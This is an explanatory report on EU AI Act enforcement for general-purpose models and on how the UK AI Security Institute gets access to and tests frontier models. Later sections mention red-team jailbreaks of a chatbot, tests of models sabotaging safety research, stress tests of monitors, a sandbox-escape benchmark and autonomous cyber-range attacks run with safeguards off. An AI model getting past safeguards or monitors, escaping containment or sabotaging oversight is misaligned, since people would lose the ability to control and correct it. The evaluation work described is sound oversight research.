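The Code requires independent outsiders, as well as the company's own staff, to evaluate the model. The company chooses the outsiders, but they must not depend on it for money, operations or management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. The company can release the model without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If the call and the testing that followed each took 20 business days, the imaginary company would have to start looking by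 early July to release on 1 September.

The recommended testing time is close to what at least one developer already allowed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) looked at Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before the Code. The longest continuous access any outside group had before release was between three and five weeks. Testers could use the model with its safety filters off, but even those with the deepest access could only send it prompts and read the answers ("black-box" access), not inspect its internal workings. Under the Code, evaluators should also see the model's internal signals and its written reasoning, where appropriate for the test.

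The company must also give suitable outside researchers free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is one of the few ways the public can learn about the model's risks from someone other than the company.

### The report to the AI Office, and later updates

In a model report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that judgement no longer hold, and how it decided to release the model. It includes all the relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside testers. The AI Office can use the samples to check whether a test measured what the company says it did, and can ask for more. The company may redact only what its own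 country's national security laws require.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, about 22 September in this example. The public could then be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete evidence.

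The public gets much less information. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a model report must still describe the results and the safeguards at a high level.

The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its case for release, such as an incident or a new way of using the model. If the cause is a change the company itself makes to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also send the AI Office an update on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

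A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one doesn't need outside testers, and the company need not publish a summary. The earlier model must normally have gone through the full process. However, a model released before the Code was published can also serve as the reference, even if it never went through that process, provided there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that add no material risk. These exemptions are therefore of little use for a company's most powerful new model and matter more for smaller models that are still above the compute threshold.

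### What signing changes, and who has signed

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code, but signing changes how it shows that it meets them. A signatory can rely on the Code, while other companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. They also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently.

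Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, and the Code states that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard, are in a stronger position because the Act requires regulators to presume that they comply with the duties the standard covers. Such a standard is meant to replace the Code once it exists.

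Signatories had another advantage in the first year. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all the chapters relevant to them. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are not on the list.

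Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must still meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties, and show the Commission how it does so by other means.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go into more detail than the Act, since Article 55 contains nothing about free access for outside researchers or six-monthly updates. But refusing has not obviously given Meta more certainty. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and officials will probably compare them with the Code.

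### How companies compare with the Code

Several researchers have compared companies' documents with the Code or something close to it, but none of the studies below measures compliance with the final version.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched published documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for precedents for the safety measures in a draft of the Code. The researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This weakens the claim that the drafters invented demands the industry had never considered. It does not mean that any one company was doing all of these things, and the researchers warned against reading their work as a judgement of compliance.

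In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power rather than from the Code. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and both have signed the Code. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

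The criteria overlap with the Code enough to show where companies had the most work to do:

| What the Code requires or encourages | What Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers of risk | All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used words such as "severe" |
| A search for risks beyond the four named ones | Most scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks |
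| A senior executive who oversees risk and does not also run research or products | The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
| A record of what changed in the framework and why | Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification |

The low totals call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in public, not what they did, and a company may put more in the version it sends to the AI Office. They also point out that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Even so, unless a public framework sets a measurable limit, outsiders cannot tell when the company has exceeded it.

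Signing has not made companies noticeably more open either. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the public documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories did better on explaining how to use and deploy a model (63.0% against 46.8%) but worse on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing and energy use (5.6% against 16.7%). The difference may have little to do with the Code, because more of the non-signatories' models are open-weight, and releasing a model's weights involves documenting more of it. Most technical documentation under the Code goes to the AI Office and downstream companies, so a signatory can comply while telling the public very little.

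### How much rests on the companies' own word

In November 2026, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued in a letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including training compute figures and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

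The criticism accurately describes what happens before release. The company estimates its own compute, writes its own limits, chooses its testers and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, a conclusion it has a commercial interest in reaching. Much of the public evidence also comes from the companies. For example, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work fits the Code.

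The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under *Article 92* if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the same access as the company's employees have, including the model's weights and source code. It can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company cannot see which weaknesses they are looking for. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, after considering any contracts they have had with the company in at least the previous year.

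Some evidence can also reach the AI Office without passing through the company's management. EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Either could reveal a test result that a company left out of its report.

These powers let the AI Office check a provider's statements, but two weaknesses remain. First, checking takes expert staff. When the experts who led the work on the safety chapter finished it in July 2025, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that it would otherwise lose talent to places like AISI, which recruited faster and offered unusually high pay for government work. Second, a test can show what a model can do, but not how much risk is acceptable. If the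 AI Office thinks a company's limits are too loose, it has to argue that they fall short of the general wording of Article 55, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

So far the Commission has preferred to ask companies questions. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not sufficient. In November 2026, after safety incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers will again come from the companies, so the AI Office will need its own tests if it wants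 to confirm them.

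## How the EU investigates and punishes breaches

The AI Office has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It shares supervision of AI systems with member state authorities, but the Digital Omnibus gave it sole charge of many of the best-known systems, including ChatGPT and the AI features of the largest online platforms.

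### Who supervises what

| Subject | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems from the company that made the underlying model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Other AI systems | National authorities |
| Most deployers, whichever system they use | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

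The national bodies are called market surveillance authorities, a term from EU product law. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has the same role for those institutions' use of AI and can fine them.

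Two other bodies advise but cannot give orders or impose fines. The AI Board brings together the member states. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model, and the Commission informs it of fines. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model's systemic risk. They can also ask the Commission to demand information they need from a provider. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

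### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

Under Article 75, as amended in July 2026, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also has sole charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) names Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among the services affected.

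If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool. If a French start-up built the same tool on OpenAI's model, the French authorities would supervise the tool and the AI Office would still supervise the model. An employer using either tool would answer to its own national authority, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are the provider or belong to the provider's group.

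National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company made both the system and the model it uses. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The change spares companies 27 different readings of the law for one product. But a national authority that suspects that ChatGPT breaches the law must send the AI Office a reasoned request rather than act alone. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If the Office declines, it must explain why.

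The AI Act overlaps with the DSA, which already requires large platforms to assess their risks. The Omnibus treats those assessments as the starting point for AI on the platforms too. However, the Commission may use information it obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, its DSA team and the AI Office could hold evidence about the same chatbot and be unable to share it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a recommendation by the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald that the two teams connect their risk assessments, now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

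In January 2026, before its AI Act powers began, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over the chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can ask national authorities to call in the police if someone obstructs an inspection, and it needs a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. It can also order a company to preserve data, and can charge a company that broke the rules the full cost of supervision and enforcement.

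A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends, but the Office can reopen it if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty.

### From questions to fines: the powers over models

The powers over models come from a different part of the Act and escalate in steps. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding information, access or changes.

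The Commission can begin by asking for the documentation that a provider must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

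The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself. Article 92 does not require it to exhaust its written questions first if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Under procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Office can ask for employee-level access to the model and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also set minimum connection speeds so that a company cannot obstruct the tests with a slow connection. The company may challenge an outside expert's independence, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

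The European Commission can also demand changes from a provider. *Article 93* lets it tell the provider to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined, so they work much like orders.

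Recalling a model will be much easier if the company runs it on its own servers. If the company has published the weights, it can take them down, but people who have already downloaded them will still have copies.

Finally, the Commission can fine a provider under *Article 101* for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. A company can therefore owe a fine for obstructing an investigation even if its model turns out to be safe.

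Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

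The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or for access to the model, restarts the five-year period. The total limit is normally ten years, not counting time when a case is before the Court.

The AI Office has some stronger powers over AI systems than over AI models. The Omnibus introduced both inspections and daily penalties for systems. For models, Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to search a provider's offices. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up daily until a company complies, but authorises only fines. This is odd because the largest risks the Act covers come from models. The difference may matter less for a company such as OpenAI, which supplies both models and systems.

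### Whether the Commission can act before release

Press accounts differ on how the Act applies before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that the Act generally exempts testing done before release.

The legal text mostly supports the Times. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The European Commission likewise says the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market. Articles 91 to 93 do not require a company to wait for approval.

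The Commission's powers are less clear once a company has notified it of a model in training, because the Commission counts pre-training as part of a model's lifecycle. The Commission could argue that it may at least ask questions about the model, and the company could reply that the definition excludes such models.

Under its July rules, the Commission can also order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This wording seems to cover a first release as well as the continued supply of a model already on sale. The Commission can order such measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation.

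A company might challenge the emergency power in court. The Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for its proceedings, and a power to block a release arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability.

Therefore, the Commission can probably stop a release in an emergency, but it does not routinely examine models beforehand. It might also learn of a danger too late, because a company that has signed the Code of Practice can deliver its model report on the day of release.

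A few high-risk AI systems will need a third-party assessment before sale. Where the AI Office supervises the system, the Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for the assessment. Specialist testing firms will carry it out, and the provider will pay. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, this currently applies only to biometric systems, and those rules do not take effect until December 2027.

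### How large a fine can be

For a breach of the rules on models, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Above that, the percentage sets the limit. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The maximum fine for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

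| Worldwide turnover | Maximum for a model breach | Maximum for a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.8 billion |

The smallest company in the table faces the largest fine relative to its turnover, up to 15% for a model breach. For most breaches involving AI systems, the Omnibus lowered the maximum fine for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Their maximum is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so one with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million. Article 101 doesn't offer model providers the same relief.

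The maximum fine for a company that fails to manage the risk of its model helping to build a weapon is thus less than half that for a company that uses AI to infer its employees' emotions. One possible justification is that a ban is clear, while companies and regulators can reasonably disagree about whether a risk assessment was good enough. But the lower maximum also limits how much a fine can deter a company from doing too little to manage the risks of its most dangerous models.

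These are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the company made under the Code.

The daily penalties for AI systems could eventually add up to more than a fine. The drafting is clumsy, but the sensible reading is that each day's penalty can be up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For the company with €40 billion in annual turnover, that is about €5.5 million a day. After 219 days of refusing to comply, the total would reach 3% of annual turnover, which is the maximum fine for most breaches by a large company.

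### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September. The August date is more reliable because Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU. Only Mills reports the number of recipients, which was more than 30.

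The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended Act's rules for AI systems, a "simple request" is one that a company may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct. For models, Article 91 has no voluntary version and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, so a company that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a risk.

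The AI Office's broad questions to many companies were what observers had expected. In July, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office would probably begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. In November, the office followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents.

The AI Office also relies on outsiders to tell it about breaches. Any person or company can use its complaint tool, but only for AI systems that the Office supervises. Businesses that build on a model can complain about it through a separate channel. Someone worried about a model itself, rather than a product such as ChatGPT, therefore has no formal way to complain unless they run such a business or work with the provider.

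Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use the whistleblower tool, which the Commission launched in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that it is the only one of the three channels that accepts anonymous reports. Anonymity suits this channel because an engineer who has seen an alarming test result has more to lose by giving a name than a business customer does.

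On 12 October the Commission published draft rules for proceedings against providers of AI systems. The limitation periods would be much the same as in the July rules on models, with a five-year period that six kinds of investigative step would restart, and a ten-year cap. Companies would be able to see confidential evidence only through outside advisers. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. They were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute last updated the page for its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

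There is no public sign that the Commission has yet fined a model provider or formally found a breach under the AI Act. Mätzler's article of 2 December, published four months after the Commission's powers began, was still about the first requests.

### Who does the work

Reports of the AI Office's staffing appear to conflict, partly because the number 38 occurs twice:

- **36 people.** This is the size of the evaluation unit in Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
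- **38 people.** A Commission official gave this figure for the AI safety team to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.
- **38 additional people.** The Commission has proposed this many new posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.
- **About 40 people.** The New York Times gave this figure in September for the AI safety unit.

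The 36, the first 38 and the "about 40" are almost certainly counts of the same unit, taken at different times or rounded. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU had "rolled out a new team" and was expanding the Office by 38 people, which makes a proposed expansion sound complete.

The official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance. That team and the safety team, the two closest to enforcement, had 72 people combined. If the budget funds all the new posts, the office's total staff will rise to 183.

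Eight think tanks asked the Commission for a larger increase, from the 36 staff they counted to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but left the amount to the budget process.

The Commission can supplement its staff by hiring outside experts for evaluations, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing. But officials still have to decide what to test, judge the results and defend them against companies with far larger technical teams. Supervising AI on the largest platforms will also take up their time.

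Member states have also been slow to name their authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's April list also had eight: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The last three had yet to finalise their choice.

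A country missing a contact point may still have an authority, and others may have reported theirs since. But the delays continued into the enforcement period. Denmark still had not named its supervisor in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a late member state. Until a country has a working authority, no one is likely to enforce the bans and transparency rules against most local providers and deployers.

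### The dispute over pace

One critic is Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally and party colleague of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, he said the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-moving events and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

The Commission has not answered Voss directly. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said at a conference around the same time that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and called for closer co-operation among national AI safety organisations. In July an official had told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

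Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models. SaferAI and other organisations had also written to the Commission, saying that the system's credibility depended on the Commission's willingness to use penalties.

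Penalties can also strain relations with the United States. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the leading model developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks.

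Voss is right that the Commission's visible response has been modest, but the absence of fines is weak evidence for his view. The AI Office sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining its powers, and a fine requires an investigation, preliminary findings and time for the company to reply. Some of the problem also lies in the law rather than in officials' determination, because the Act may not cover an incident that happens while a company is testing an unreleased model.

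Touzet's advice is more useful because the AI Office can follow it with its current staff and powers. The office could evaluate one leading model itself to investigate a systemic risk, without first proving a breach. That would show whether a team of about 40 can do the job.

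## How the UK institute gets access to models and tests them

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as the EU AI Office's safety unit, but it has no right to access a model before its public release. It depends on agreements with developers, and on being useful enough that developers keep to those agreements.

### Money, staff and computers

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year on its website. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, gives £360 million. That is probably a total for several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at the current rate. The article says AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

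Recruiting staff is harder for AISI than getting funding. Staff below senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to join. The technical team has still grown since May 2024, when it had just over 30 people. One attraction is access to models. In its job advertisements, AISI offers researchers "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute".

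Many of AISI's leaders come from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. AISI could hardly test frontier models without people who have worked on them, but their links to the companies give outsiders a reason to want its results made public.

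AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which are provided through a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares these machines with other researchers, so that sum is not part of its own budget. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

### Agreements with developers

DSIT (2026), the ministry that housed AISI until July, reported that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI has announced arrangements including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In return for access, a company gets expert testers who look for weaknesses before criminals do, and test results that are more credible than its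 own.

AISI can often test a model before release, sometimes in more than one version. Companies also give it versions with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Since 2026 it has tested some of the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally on their own models.

Accounts differ on how much AISI learns about the way companies build their models. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. The EU's AI Office has an advantage here because it can require a provider to hand over a file on the model's architecture and training.

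AISI can get access to a model only shortly before its launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of that OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it about a week later. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was then the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

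AISI publishes a good deal of its research but keeps much of it private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would also help attackers. But when AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether it found no problems, found some and kept them confidential, or never tested the model.

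### What AISI studies

AISI's main research areas, with an example of each, are:

| Area | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyber-attacks? | Simulated company networks for models to attack |
| Chemistry and biology | How much can AI help someone make a dangerous substance? | Tests of whether AI agents can rebuild specialist biology software |
| Safeguards | How well do a model's protections prevent misuse? | Attempts by experts to get past them |
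| Alignment | Does a model behave as intended? | Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research |
| Control | Can people oversee a model that does not fully behave as intended? | Stress tests of companies' internal monitors |
| Autonomy | Can a model do AI research, copy itself or evade control? | A benchmark on escaping from a sealed test environment |
| Human influence | Can AI change people's views? | Large experiments on political persuasion |
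| Societal resilience | How can society cope as AI spreads? | Joint research with Microsoft |

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. With Inspect, a researcher can set tasks for a model, give it tools, let it work through many steps and have another model grade the outcome. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, although most groups cannot get access to the model tested if it is unreleased.

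### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI developed its largest published cyber test of 2026 after an older test became too easy. The older test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to attack. NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges, because a test that the best models pass can't measure how much better later models are.

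The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, system administrators and researchers. Designers of the earlier ranges had planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none.

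Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research network, and it received no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) published the outcome on 1 December, and press reports give the detailed figures:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
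|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The models also formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

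GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Even a 78% success rate would be a very large change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

The caveats matter more than the sample size. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out the main ones:

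- **No active defenders.** The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- **Safeguards off.** OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse were disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do.
- **Extra access by mistake.** An error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
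- **An unusual network.** It was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked one of Windows's built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation.

Because of the configuration error, the test is better evidence of what the models can do once they reach an internal network than of whether they can get there. The most important difference from a well-run company is probably the absence of defenders, since a company's staff would have time to notice an attack lasting 15 hours. In other ways, the test may have understated the models' ability, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

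These caveats weaken conclusions about real companies more than conclusions about progress. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and got nowhere.

AISI tests a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. Testers study the model with its safeguards off to learn what it could do for someone who stole it or got past its protections. A **red team**, which plays the part of attackers, measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards when they are on. In May 2026 the red team's leader, Xander Davies, told the New York Times that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

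The NCSC responded to the published Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their own risks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability that OpenAI itself defines. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

A cyber range shows whether a model can carry out one long attack. To measure progress over time, AISI uses a larger set of shorter tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures progress by **time horizon**, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate.

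AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs models on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. Finally, it fits a curve to the task lengths for the best models at each date.

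The curve gave a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had estimated eight months in November 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, rounded the newer figure to five months when he told Parliament about it in September (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

The difference between the two estimates is large when it continues for a year:

- doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long after a year
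- doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times as long after a year

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take a model about 4.9 doublings, or about 23 months at 4.7 months each. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI does not know whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

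It may not be able to find out with these tasks. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, so the set cannot measure the limits of a model that reliably completes every task. The estimates for long tasks also rest on only six examples, with few human timings.

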